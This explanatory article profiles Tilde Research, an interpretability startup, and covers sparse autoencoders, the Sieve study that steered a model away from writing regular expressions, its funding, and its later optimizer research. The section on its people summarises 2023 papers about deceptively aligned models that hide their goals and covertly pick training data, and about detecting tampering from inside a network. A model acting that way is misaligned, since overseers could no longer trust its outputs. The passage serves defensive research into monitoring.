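# Tilde Research: an interpretability startup, its work and its place among similar companies

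## Founding, people and funding

Tilde Research is a small artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Since 2024 it has tried to use this research to make tools for controlling models and, more recently, to find better ways of building and training them. The company has raised $8 million from investors. It first became widely known among researchers in December 2024, when it published a method for keeping a code-writing model from using one kind of code.

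A training procedure builds a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Engineers do not write the rules the model uses to answer questions, and they can inspect every weight without learning why it chose one word over another. Interpretability research tries to explain those choices, and Tilde bet that such explanations would have commercial value. In an early job advertisement, Tilde Research's *ML Researcher*, the company described its mission as building "moonshot, applied interpretability solutions" and predicted that understanding models would bring large gains in speed, performance and safety. Its company entry on a recruitment site, Built In's *Tilde*, includes the sentence "Interpretability is the most important problem in the world."

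### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Tilde Research describes activations as the model's "mental state" in the documentation for *Activault*, its tool for collecting and storing them. A sample file in the documentation holds more than 500 million numbers. These are the activations from a single point inside Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, with 8,192 numbers per token.

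One of those numbers rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to "this text is a regular expression". (A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text. For example, `\d{4}` matches any four digits.) When the model processes a token inside a regex, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). That is twice the regex direction, so the feature is present with strength 2.

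But suppose the toy model also has a direction (1, 0) for "program code" and a direction (0, 1) for "punctuation". Then 1.2 units of code plus 1.6 units of punctuation add up to exactly the same activation, so we need something other than arithmetic to choose between the two descriptions.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, chooses by favouring descriptions that use few features. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that takes an activation apart into features and then rebuilds it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, start from a standard version with two steps. In slightly simplified notation, the encoding step is

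z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoding step is

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list z holds one strength for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and the columns of the matrix D are the feature directions. E is the matrix that turns an activation into strengths, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training sets all of these except ReLU, which is fixed, so as to minimise

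loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the active features, multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher chooses.

With λ = 0.4 in the toy model, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for describing the activation as regex alone and 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12 for describing it as code plus punctuation, so training favours the regex description. But the penalty also trains the SAE to understate how strongly features are present. If the SAE outputs a strength of 1.8 instead of the true 2, the error rises to 0.04 but the penalty falls to 0.72, so the total drops from 0.8 to 0.76.

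To avoid this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues used a version called TopK that removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. With k = 1, an encoder that compares the toy activation with each of the three directions gets 1.2 for code, 2.0 for regex and 1.6 for punctuation. It keeps the 2.0 and rebuilds the activation exactly.

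An SAE finds directions without labels or a list of concepts to look for. A person or another model then examines the texts on which each feature is active and guesses what it stands for. Working without labels makes the method attractive, but at real scale it takes a lot of compute. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million dictionary entries and learned from GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries in some of their SAEs stopped activating during training; in the largest, they reduced this to 7%. The reconstruction was still lossy. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's output, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The SAE's features evidently miss a good deal of what GPT-4 relies on.

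### Steering and linear probes

Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they can use it to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering. In the toy case, an engineer subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation while the model is running, so the later layers receive an activation with no "regex" component. Adding the direction instead would push the model towards writing a regex.

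The code for *Sieve*, Tilde Research's December 2024 study, includes "constant" steering, which manipulates the feature directly throughout, and "conditional" forms, which depend on whether the feature is active. It also includes a simpler alternative that needs no SAE, usually called a steering vector. Its direction is the difference between the average activations on texts that show the concept and the average on texts that do not.

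A linear probe is simpler still and is used mainly to detect a concept. The researcher collects activations, labels each one "regex" or "not regex", and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A probe for the toy model might compute 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, minus 5, and convert the result into a probability. For the regex token (1.2, 1.6), the sum is 5, which gives a probability above 99%. For an ordinary code token at (1.2, 0), the sum is −1.4, which gives about 20%. Training a probe takes little compute, but someone has to know in advance which concept matters and supply the labelled examples.

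When Tilde started, researchers disagreed about whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods, such as linear probes, could not, and the dispute has continued. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that an SAE's features are hard to verify because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. They proposed gathering indirect evidence by testing whether SAEs beat existing methods on practical tasks. Goodfire, a larger interpretability company, has likewise called the practical value of SAE features on tasks with labelled data "contested". The question matters more to a company selling applied interpretability than to an academic group, since a customer who can get the same result from a linear probe has little reason to pay for an SAE.

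### The people

No reliable public page lists Tilde Research's founders or its leaders' positions. The company says little about itself. The full description on its GitHub page, where it publishes its code, is "Doing cool things." The *Tilde* entry in the startup directory Startups.fm has a heading for founders but no names under it.

Tilde Research credits Sieve, its best-known early study, to Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin, in that order. It calls the work a collaboration "between Tilde and Adam Karvonen", and Tilde Research, Inc. and Karvonen share the copyright in the software licence, so the study's first author was an outside collaborator. Later Tilde publications list Alec Dewulf, Li Yang and Ashley Zhang among their authors. Authorship does not show whether someone was an employee, an intern or a guest, and for most of these people Tilde has published nothing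 that does.

Pai has the most extensive public record of the group. An undated profile by Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, a university group, describes him as a second-year student of mathematics and computer science, interested mainly in mechanistic interpretability (which tries to identify a network's actual computations) and in how networks learn. He had already worked in machine learning labs at Harvard, NASA Harvest and the drug company Regeneron. His collaborators were Rylan Schaeffer, a doctoral student, and Andres Carranza, a fellow undergraduate. Carranza's profile by the same university group describes him as working with Pai under Schaeffer's guidance. Neither profile mentions Tilde.

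The three of them wrote two short papers with Arnuv Tandon and Sanmi Koyejo for a workshop in July 2023. Both are about monitoring a network from the inside, which Pai was thinking about roughly a year before the company appeared.

*Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) addresses the worry that a capable model might behave reasonably on the surface while pursuing some other goal. Testing outputs would miss this, because such a model's outputs would look fine. The researchers wanted to check whether a model produces its answers for the normal reasons, an idea they took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They proposed watching for oddities within a single layer, in how patterns pass from one layer to the next, and in circuits, which are small subnetworks that carry out a particular job. They conceded that nobody yet knew how to define "normal" usefully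 at any of these levels.

The paper also covers threats that arise earlier in a model's life. Models had begun to generate training data for other models, and the group knew of no way to check whether a model had selected that data for a purpose of its own. They had a similar concern about updating single facts by editing a model's weights directly. A few harmless-looking corrections, such as a new US president and a new world chess champion, might together change the model's behaviour in ways no one predicted. They did not test this possibility experimentally.

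The companion paper, *FACADE* (Pai, Carranza and colleagues, 2023), sketches a way to detect tampering with a network or attacks on it. The method would first group the network's activations into clusters without using labels, with one setting that controls how fine the clusters are. It would then trace the circuits that form each cluster and carry it through the network, and measure how the cluster's shape changes along the way, for instance whether it narrows or loses dimensions. Repeating this over many settings would give a statistical picture of what the circuits ordinarily do, and a circuit far outside it would be a sign of interference.

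With this method, a defender would not need to know beforehand what the attack looks like. Most circuit research at the time began with a known behaviour and searched for the circuit behind it, which is little help against an attack nobody has seen yet. However, the paper reports no test of the full method and describes it as a "blue sky" approach that would need many training examples to work at all.

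FACADE's clusters and an SAE's features are different objects, but both methods are meant to find structure in activations that nobody specified in advance, and then to act on it. Their purposes differ more clearly, since the Stanford papers are about defence against attackers and deceptive models, whereas Tilde's advertisements mentioned performance alongside safety from the beginning. A later advertisement, Tilde Research's *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)*, adds new architectures and the science of pretraining.

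Sieve lists Ben Keigwin as its fourth author, but Tilde's repositories don't include a biography or job title for Keigwin.

### The seed round

The firmest evidence about Tilde's funding comes from one of its investors, Forgepoint Capital, a venture firm that specialises in cybersecurity. Forgepoint's *2025 Year in Review* lists Tilde Research among the firm's new investments that year, puts the seed round at $8 million, and describes the company as a developer of "interpreter models to optimize AI deployments". An interpreter model in this sense is a network trained on another network's activations, such as an SAE. Forgepoint does not give an exact date or name the lead investor.

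The evidence for the fuller list of backers is weaker. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* reports that Khosla Ventures led the round and that Forgepoint, Soma Capital, Timeless, Bain Capital Ventures and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. The jobs site Simplify's *Tilde Research* entry also mentions Khosla and backers from the two AI laboratories, but leaves the funding total blank. The amount and Forgepoint's participation are well supported. Khosla probably led the round, since two sites mention the firm, but both may well have drawn on the same announcement.

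Tilde's $8 million is a modest sum for an AI laboratory. It is the smallest amount Forgepoint Capital discloses for its new investments of 2025, and Goodfire later raised $150 million in a single round, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Training even a mid-sized language model from scratch can consume a large part of a budget like Tilde's, so the company had good reason to care about efficiency. For example, Tilde says that Activault, which it built mainly for training SAEs, cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight.

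### Conflicting directories and other Tildes

Business directories disagree about Tilde's founding year, staff size and headquarters. Simplify gives 2024 as the founding year and Startups.fm gives 2020. No evidence supports the earlier date, while 2024 matches the copyright line in Tilde's own software licence. Distill Intelligence lists 2 to 10 employees, Built In lists 10, and Simplify lists 11 to 50. A team of around ten would fit most of these figures and the short author lists on Tilde's papers. Some directories place the headquarters in San Francisco and others in Palo Alto, and the company's job advertisements have used both cities.

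Some of the confusion comes from the name. An older, unrelated company called Tilde, based in Latvia, makes language technology and in October 2025 released TildeOpen, an open language model for European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) acknowledges support from the European Union, Latvia's recovery plan and a Finnish supercomputing centre, rather than from Khosla and Forgepoint. Tilde.run, a product that lets companies undo the actions of AI agents, is also unrelated.

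Distill Intelligence nonetheless files news of both under Tilde Research, together with a search-ranking method whose acronym is TILDE. In its one-line summary, it credits Tilde Research with new tools for "operational safety", which probably refers to Tilde.run. Simplify lists confusion with the Latvian firm among the risks to Tilde Research's business.

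## The 2024 Sieve study: steering models away from regular expressions

Sieve began with a practical problem at another company, Benchify, which develops a code review tool that writes down properties a program should have and checks the program against them. One example on Benchify's website is that a function for the distance between two points on the globe should return zero when both points are the same. A computer can check a property like this on thousands of generated inputs without anyone working out the right answer for each one. Programmers call such checks fuzz tests, and Benchify used language models to write them.

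The models kept using regular expressions in their tests. Benchify had noticed that a model was much more likely to write a test free of false alarms when it used ordinary string operations, even though such tests covered less. For example, a test for a function that tidies up email addresses might use a regular expression that expects lower-case letters, an @ sign, more letters and then ".com". If the function correctly returns ana2@post.org, the test fails. A test that only checks for an @ sign would miss many real bugs, but it would accept this address.

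Telling the model to avoid regexes did not solve the problem. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, summarised Benchify's attempts in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts. The company's instructions were already long and complicated, and changing them to stop the regexes caused other problems with the model's output. The engineers had also tried using a second model to rewrite the answers.

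### How the method works

Tilde found the SAE feature for regexes, monitored it while the model wrote, and intervened only when the feature became active. The released code stores the feature's number and layer in a file, so anyone who wants to suppress a different concept must first find a suitable feature and then change those entries by hand.

For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the researchers used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind published earlier in 2024. The SAE takes activations from layer 8 and has about 16,000 features, roughly 71 of which are active on an average token. DeepMind trained it on the pretrained model, but Sieve steered the instruction-tuned version, so the method relied on the regex feature meaning the same thing in both models.

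During generation, a small piece of code known as a hook runs at the chosen layer. Marks, in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, described the hook after looking at the release: it computes the strengths of the specified features and shifts the activations along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount. For a single feature, the simplest rule that fits this description is

z = ReLU(e · x + c)

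x′ = x − s z d

Here x is the activation, e and c are the part of the encoder that detects regexes, and d is the feature's direction. The engineer chooses s, the strength of the intervention. When z is zero, the activation passes through unchanged.

The following numbers are illustrative. In the toy model with two numbers per token, the regex direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder has an offset of −0.5 so that weak matches don't activate the feature. The model has just written `import` and is likely to write `re`, Python's regex module, next. Its activation is (1.5, 1.0). The encoder computes 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.2, so the feature is active. With s = 1, the hook subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and passes (0.78, 0.04) to the next layer. The encoder's output for this new activation would be exactly zero. With s = 2, the result is (0.06, −0.92), which steers the model away from regexes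 more strongly.

At a token unrelated to regexes, with activation (0.5, 0.1), the encoder computes −0.12, ReLU turns that into zero, and the hook does nothing. Constant steering would subtract the same (0.72, 0.96) as before, leaving (−0.22, −0.86), which is a large change. The code also offers a conditional version that, judging by its name, decides whether to steer once per input instead of once per token.

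Marks pointed out that this takes less compute than running the whole SAE, since the hook uses only the chosen features. But someone still has to train the SAE first.

### The experiment

For the larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tilde trained its own SAEs. Their release page, *sieve_coding*, describes TopK SAEs for layers 8, 10 and 12 that keep 64 or 512 features per token. Tilde trained them on 1 billion tokens of Python code and programming instructions, a fortieth of what OpenAI used for its largest SAE. Training took around nine hours of computation on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The narrow training data helped limit the computation needed, and Tilde advises against using these SAEs for general purposes.

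Tilde Research compared constant and conditional SAE steering with two methods that learn from labelled examples, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and a linear probe. CAA, a version of the steering vector, takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples. If regex texts average (1.4, 1.3) in the toy model and other texts average (0.8, 0.5), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), exactly the regex direction. But if the regex examples also happen to contain more program code, their average might rise to (1.9, 1.3). The vector would then be (1.1, 0.8), and subtracting it would suppress some ordinary programming along with the regexes. A linear probe can pick up accidental differences between its examples in much the same way.

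The researchers generated 200 outputs for each method and checked them for regexes. The code also includes a language model that judges output quality. To look for wider damage to the model's abilities, they ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. A single method took about eight hours on one chip, nearly as long as training the Llama SAEs, and the probes took longer because they needed data first. MMLU took one to two hours for all the methods together.

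Stronger steering usually removes more of the unwanted behaviour but also does more damage, so the researchers tried each method at several strengths and plotted the trade-off. Tilde claims "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods, meaning that at any given level of damage they removed at least as much of the unwanted behaviour as the alternatives. The repository supports this with plotted curves but gives no success rates in its text.

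With samples of 200 outputs, small gaps between the curves may be due to chance. If a method's true rate of avoiding regexes is 50%, the measured rate will usually fall between 43% and 57%. Two methods near that level would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

MMLU is also a fairly easy test for conditional steering. A question about history or medicine should not activate a regex feature, and if it doesn't, the hook does nothing and the score cannot change. A good result therefore shows mainly that the encoder rarely fires by mistake. Code quality matters more to a customer like Benchify, because the intervention operates during code generation.

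### Reactions to the result

Marks called Sieve, "if true", the first known application of SAEs to a problem found in the wild, and a big milestone for interpretability. Until then, researchers had mostly tested SAEs on tasks they had chosen themselves. Benchify had a problem before anyone proposed using an SAE to solve it, and Marks gave Karvonen particular credit for spotting it.

Marks thought the SAE needed no labelled regex data and caused fewer side effects than the alternatives. The first advantage seemed less impressive here than it might elsewhere, because collecting good regex examples looked "tricky and annoying" to Marks, but not impossible. Someone skilled at generating synthetic data could perhaps train a probe that beat the SAE. Marks saw about a 30% chance that Tilde's researchers had simply been unlucky with their probe data.

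The second advantage surprised Marks more, because an instruction in plain English should be a precise way to tell a model what to avoid. The most likely explanation was that small models struggle with many instructions at once. If so, the problem should fade as models improve, and so should the need for steering. Marks thought steering would stay useful longer for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

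Another commenter found the lack of side effects unsurprising, since a conditional hook is inactive most of the time, while a prompt is present on every input. On this view, the method's success is mostly due to the encoder's role as a detector. The fairest comparison for conditional SAE steering would then be a steering vector that a linear probe switches on and off, and the result would again depend on the quality of the probe's training data. Tilde's code includes a comparison of SAE encoders, CAA vectors and linear probes as classifiers.

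In a reply to Marks, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked why Benchify could not just detect regexes in the output and generate those lines again, a method called rejection sampling. A short program can recognise most regexes in Python, and the method doesn't require an SAE, labelled data or access to the model's internals.

In *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen conceded that rejection sampling was "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and predicted that it would do well on this task. Karvonen also agreed with Marks that the system would probably have to regenerate whole blocks of code. By the time a model writes a line containing a regex, it may already have left out the imports or variables that another solution would need. Karvonen expected steering to be more useful for behaviour that no simple text search can detect, and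 said the team was looking for such tasks at other companies.

Regenerating also takes more attempts when a customer has many requirements, as one participant in the discussion calculated. If a model breaks a single rule 10% of the time, it needs an average of 1.11 attempts per acceptable answer, and cutting the failure rate to 1% barely lowers that number. With 20 independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it needs about 8.2 attempts. At a 1% failure rate per rule, it needs about 1.2. But steering against 20 behaviours at once would require 20 interventions in the same model, and Sieve tested only one.

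Arthur Conmy, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind Gemma Scope, had suggested checking for regexes every 100 tokens or so. When it found one, the system would go back, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here", and let the model continue. Pai thought this a reasonable baseline but worried about the computation needed to regenerate text and the difficulty of placing a useful comment. Pai's team had tried repeating the instruction just before the model began to write, without success, though Pai called this "very circumstantial evidence". Regenerating text may take less computation than Pai feared, because a server can store and reuse its computations for the earlier text.

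These experiments would have been easy to run, and leaving them out weakens the claim in Sieve's full title, *SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task*. The study supports only the narrower claim that SAE steering beat the particular probes and steering vectors Tilde built, on a task where Benchify's prompts had failed.

Benchify did not put the system into use, at least at the time. Karvonen said the company was prioritizing parts of its product unrelated to machine learning, so the team left Sieve as a case study. The demonstration also ran on Transformers, a popular software library that Shlegeris considered too slow for most commercial services. Fast serving software is harder to modify. One commenter proposed adding an almost empty layer to the model, with weights set to perform the steering, so that such software could run it like any other network.

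### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Sieve used its SAE both to detect regexes and to steer the model away from them. Later studies mostly tested detection and steering separately, and the results for detection were discouraging.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE-based probes on 113 datasets in February 2025. They included the conditions in which an SAE seemed most likely to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods a practitioner would already have brought no consistent improvement. They mention Sieve as a promising single example from a setting with little labelled data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their updated findings as "substantially more negative" than an earlier version. Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately but did not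 make better probes in these difficult conditions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made the Gemma SAE that Tilde used, reported similar problems in March 2025. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe detected it almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of request, while SAE probes did clearly worse. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. This result offers some support for Tilde's decision to train its Llama SAEs on code, but the improvement was not enough for DeepMind's team, which gave SAE research a lower priority.

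Goodfire has argued that tests on clean, well-labelled data may underrate SAEs. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately made their data scarce and noisy. A linear probe also reads a model's activations, so a company selling interpretability could use probes instead of SAEs and lose little. Prompting is a more serious competitor because it needs no access to the model's internals.

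Prompting won easily in the best-known steering comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests how well each method gets Gemma 2 models to work each of 500 concepts into their answers. A language model judges whether the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors, which are built the same way as Sieve's CAA baseline, and 0.165 for SAEs.

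*AxBench*, however, rewards a model for adding a concept that a user can usually name in a short instruction, whereas Benchify wanted to remove one, and its prompt already contained many other demands. Prompting's high score on *AxBench* therefore doesn't show that it would have worked for Benchify. The SAE results are harder to reconcile, since SAEs did worse than simple steering vectors in *AxBench* but better in Sieve.

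Part of the explanation may be how researchers choose features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the text from features that change what the model writes. Some features do only the first. When the researchers steered strongly with one such feature, the model repeated related words without giving a sensible answer. Leaving out features with little effect on the output raised the *AxBench* score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. That made SAEs competitive with other methods that work on activations, though they still scored only about half as high as prompting on that model. The higher averages cover only the features that were kept, so some of the gain may come from dropping difficult concepts.

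Sieve needed a feature that was good at both jobs, and its researchers chose one by hand for a single task, whereas *AxBench* selected its features in bulk. SAEs can perhaps steer well when a good feature exists and someone takes the trouble to find it, but it is unclear how often one exists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

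The debate over steering has since shifted somewhat in favour of SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the benchmark at the Technical University of Denmark and concluded that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They describe their work as a partial rebuttal of the original results, which they argue understated what SAEs can do.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a use of SAE features much like Sieve's. A Qwen3 model had slipped into Chinese while answering in English. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty response, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The researchers found this feature, like the regex one, by diagnosing an actual fault. But this single illustrative case provides little evidence of how reliably the technique works.

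*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026), the test closest to Sieve's subject, looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that correspond to the roles of variables in a program, such as a variable that holds the best value found so far. In one hand-picked example, adding a feature turned a function that always returned 0 into a search that passed all three of its tests. Across the experiments, however, there was only weak evidence that adding features could produce the intended role. Removing features had effects that were not very specific to the role in question, and it often made the programs less correct. This removal was much blunter than Sieve's hook because it changed the model's weights so that they could no longer write along the feature's direction, which also altered how the model read the prompt. Conditional steering might avoid some of these side effects, provided the feature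 stays inactive wherever the model doesn't need correcting.

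## 2025 and 2026: from interpretability tools to architectures and optimizers

While other groups tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful, Tilde tried to reduce the resources needed to train them. SAEs learn from a model's activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. Tilde trained Sieve's Llama SAEs on a billion tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations for that many tokens from a single point in Llama 3.3 70B would fill about 16 terabytes.

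Researchers can avoid storing so much data by running the language model each time they train an SAE, but this repeats the most expensive step. With Activault, they run the model once and upload the activations to cloud storage, along with the tokens that produced them, so that other people can train SAEs on the same data. During training, the software downloads the next files while the SAE trains on the current one. Tilde Research tried faster software for running the language model but gained almost nothing, because it produced activations much faster than Activault could upload them. In the documentation, Tilde Research also warns that large jobs can be slow and expensive, and recommends keeping the computing and the storage in the same data centre.

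### Sparse attention and mixtures of experts

Tilde's other tools from this period had less to do with interpretability. One implements Native Sparse Attention, a design that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2025. It reduces the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Native Sparse Attention makes fewer comparisons by using compressed summaries of blocks of text, along with the full detail of a few selected blocks and the most recent tokens.

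Tilde Research's *NSA* is an open version of this design for graphics chips, accompanied by the essay *Sparsity is Cool*. The example in its documentation uses blocks of 16 tokens, selects 16 blocks and keeps a window of 32 recent tokens. If the summaries cover blocks of the same size, the model compares the last token of a 4,096-token text with 256 summaries, 256 selected tokens and 32 recent ones, for a total of 544 comparisons instead of about 4,096.

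MoMoE, also from 2025, reduces the memory needed to train mixture-of-experts models. These models divide some of their layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Training normally takes a lot of memory because the system stores intermediate results until it calculates the gradients, which it uses to adjust the weights. MoMoE recalculates some of these results when they are needed instead of storing them.

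Other researchers soon outperformed MoMoE. In *SonicMoE*, Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) described MoMoE and an older program, ScatterMoE, as the state of the art and compared both with their own code on a 7-billion-parameter model with small experts. In the gradient calculation, their code's throughput was 115% higher than MoMoE's and 83% higher than ScatterMoE's. MoMoE's extra recalculation may explain why it was the slowest of the three.

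Tilde's later job advertisement added architectures and pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), which fits this change of direction. By June 2026 the company was publishing research on optimizers, the algorithms that use gradients to update a network's weights.

### How Muon works

Tilde's best-known optimizer, Aurora, is a modification of Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024. Muon has since become popular for training large models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It handles the weight matrices inside a network, and for each one it keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. Any such matrix M can be split into three parts:

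M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon throws the strengths away and changes the weights by

ΔW = −η UVᵀ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. As a result, a few strong directions in the gradient can't dominate the update. UVᵀ is known as the polar factor of M.

Suppose the momentum of a matrix with four rows and two columns has the rows (3, 0), (0, 2), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). The two strengths are about 3.01 and 2.00. Muon sets both to 1, which gives the rows (1.00, 0), (0, 1.00), (0.10, 0) and (0, 0.05). The two columns now have equal length, but the third row's update is still only a tenth of the first row's, as its momentum was.

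Muon's rule allows even more extreme cases. A matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0) is a valid update because its columns have length 1 and are at right angles, but it leaves half of the weight matrix's rows unchanged. This can only happen in tall matrices, which have more rows than columns. In a square matrix, if the columns have length 1 and are at right angles, every row also has length 1.

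### Leverage scores and dead neurons

Tall matrices occur in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. A common type of MLP computes each of its neurons as

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming activation, and SiLU is a fixed function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The vectors gᵢ and uᵢ are row i of the "gate" and "up" weight matrices, which typically have about three or four times as many rows as columns. No other neuron in the layer uses these two rows. If an optimizer updates them too little, the neuron stops learning, even if the rest of the layer is learning well.

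Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, measured this neglect with leverage scores. The leverage score of a row is the squared length of that row in UVᵀ. In the example above, the scores are 0.990, 0.998, 0.010 and 0.002. They add up to 2, the number of columns, so an even division among the four rows would give each of them 0.5. The paper also proves that

leverage of row i ≤ (length of row i in M)² / (smallest strength in Σ)²

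For the third row, the limit is 0.3² / 2.00², or about 0.022. A neuron with small gradients must therefore get a small update from Muon unless the weakest direction in the momentum is also very weak.

The neglect can then reinforce itself. A neuron with small gradients barely changes, so it keeps contributing little to the model's output. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the weights carrying the neuron's output to the next layer also get small gradients and hardly change. The neuron's gradient passes through those weights, so it stays small too.

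In Tilde's training runs with Muon, the leverage scores split early into two groups, one near the even share and the other near zero. The neurons with the lowest scores never recovered. When the researchers forced all rows of the update to have equal length, the group near zero disappeared.

They then looked for dead neurons in two models that other companies had trained with Muon. They froze each model's weights, fed it text and accumulated momentum for 1,000 steps. A neuron counted as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both matrices and its activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

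In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer, its only ordinary MLP layer, were dead. The model's experts use wide matrices, where the researchers' theory predicted that Muon would treat all neurons equally, and they found those neurons well used. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI, only about 1% of all neurons were dead, mostly in the first ten layers.

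More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all the datasets the researchers tried, which included code, mathematics and general web text. This suggests that few of them only looked dead because they specialise in one kind of text, such as program code. It is harder to show that Muon caused the dead neurons, because the researchers saw only the finished models and had no copies trained with a different optimizer for comparison. They call this part of the study preliminary. The main evidence against Muon comes from Tilde's own runs, where only the optimizer differed.

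### From Muon to Aurora

An earlier variant, NorMuon, already evened out the rows by rescaling each one after Muon's step. But rescaling rows by different amounts means the columns are no longer at right angles, so the result is no longer the polar factor, UVᵀ. Most versions of Muon only approximate UVᵀ, because exact methods are slow on graphics chips. In a 340-million-parameter model, the final loss (the model's error in predicting text) fell as the calculation became more accurate, from 2.607 with a popular quick approximation to 2.583 with a more careful one and 2.577 with the exact calculation. Dewulf and colleagues therefore had reason to think that NorMuon's departure from the polar factor was harmful.

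Their first improvement, U-NorMuon, rescales rows only in tall matrices and doesn't use running averages of row lengths. It reached a loss of 2.561, against 2.591 for Muon and 2.577 for NorMuon. These differences are small, and some of them may be due to tuning or chance. A second entry in the same comparison has the same listed settings as NorMuon but reached a loss of 2.564. The difference between those two entries, 0.013, is nearly half of U-NorMuon's gain over Muon.

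Aurora aims for both properties together. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the update U has to satisfy

UᵀU = I

and

length of every row = √(n/m)

before multiplying by the learning rate. The first condition keeps the columns at right angles with length 1. The second gives every row of a 4×2 matrix a length of √(2/4), or about 0.71. The rows (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71) satisfy both conditions, whereas the update with two empty rows fails the second.

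No simple formula finds such a matrix, so Aurora alternates between enforcing the two conditions. It evens out the row lengths, computes the polar factor of the result, and repeats both steps two or three times. It only partly evens out the rows each time, which helps the procedure converge. In the example, the third row has length 0.10 under Muon, 0.30 after one round of Aurora with a damping setting of 0.5, and 0.71 after two. The researchers prove that, under a technical condition, the procedure converges if it starts close enough to a solution. They also checked it against a more exact version that was too slow for practical training. On momentum from a real training run, both were very accurate after three rounds.

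Tilde uses Aurora only for the gate and up projections. In *Add Aurora optimizer for non-square matrices*, John Langford proposed adding Aurora to Dion, Microsoft's optimizer library, and noted that it gives results identical to Muon's on square matrices. The proposal was still open in June 2026.

### Results

Dewulf and colleagues trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Training the larger model would take about four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips at the speed they report, so a company of Tilde's size can afford such experiments. Aurora reached a lower loss than Muon and NorMuon at both sizes. It also had the best average score across eight benchmarks, 46.4% against Muon's 45.6% for the small model and 57.2% against 56.0% for the large one.

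The large model's most striking result was on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Tilde had also used in Sieve. Separating it from the other seven tests changes the picture:

| Optimizer (1.1B model) | MMLU | Average of the other seven tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 29.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
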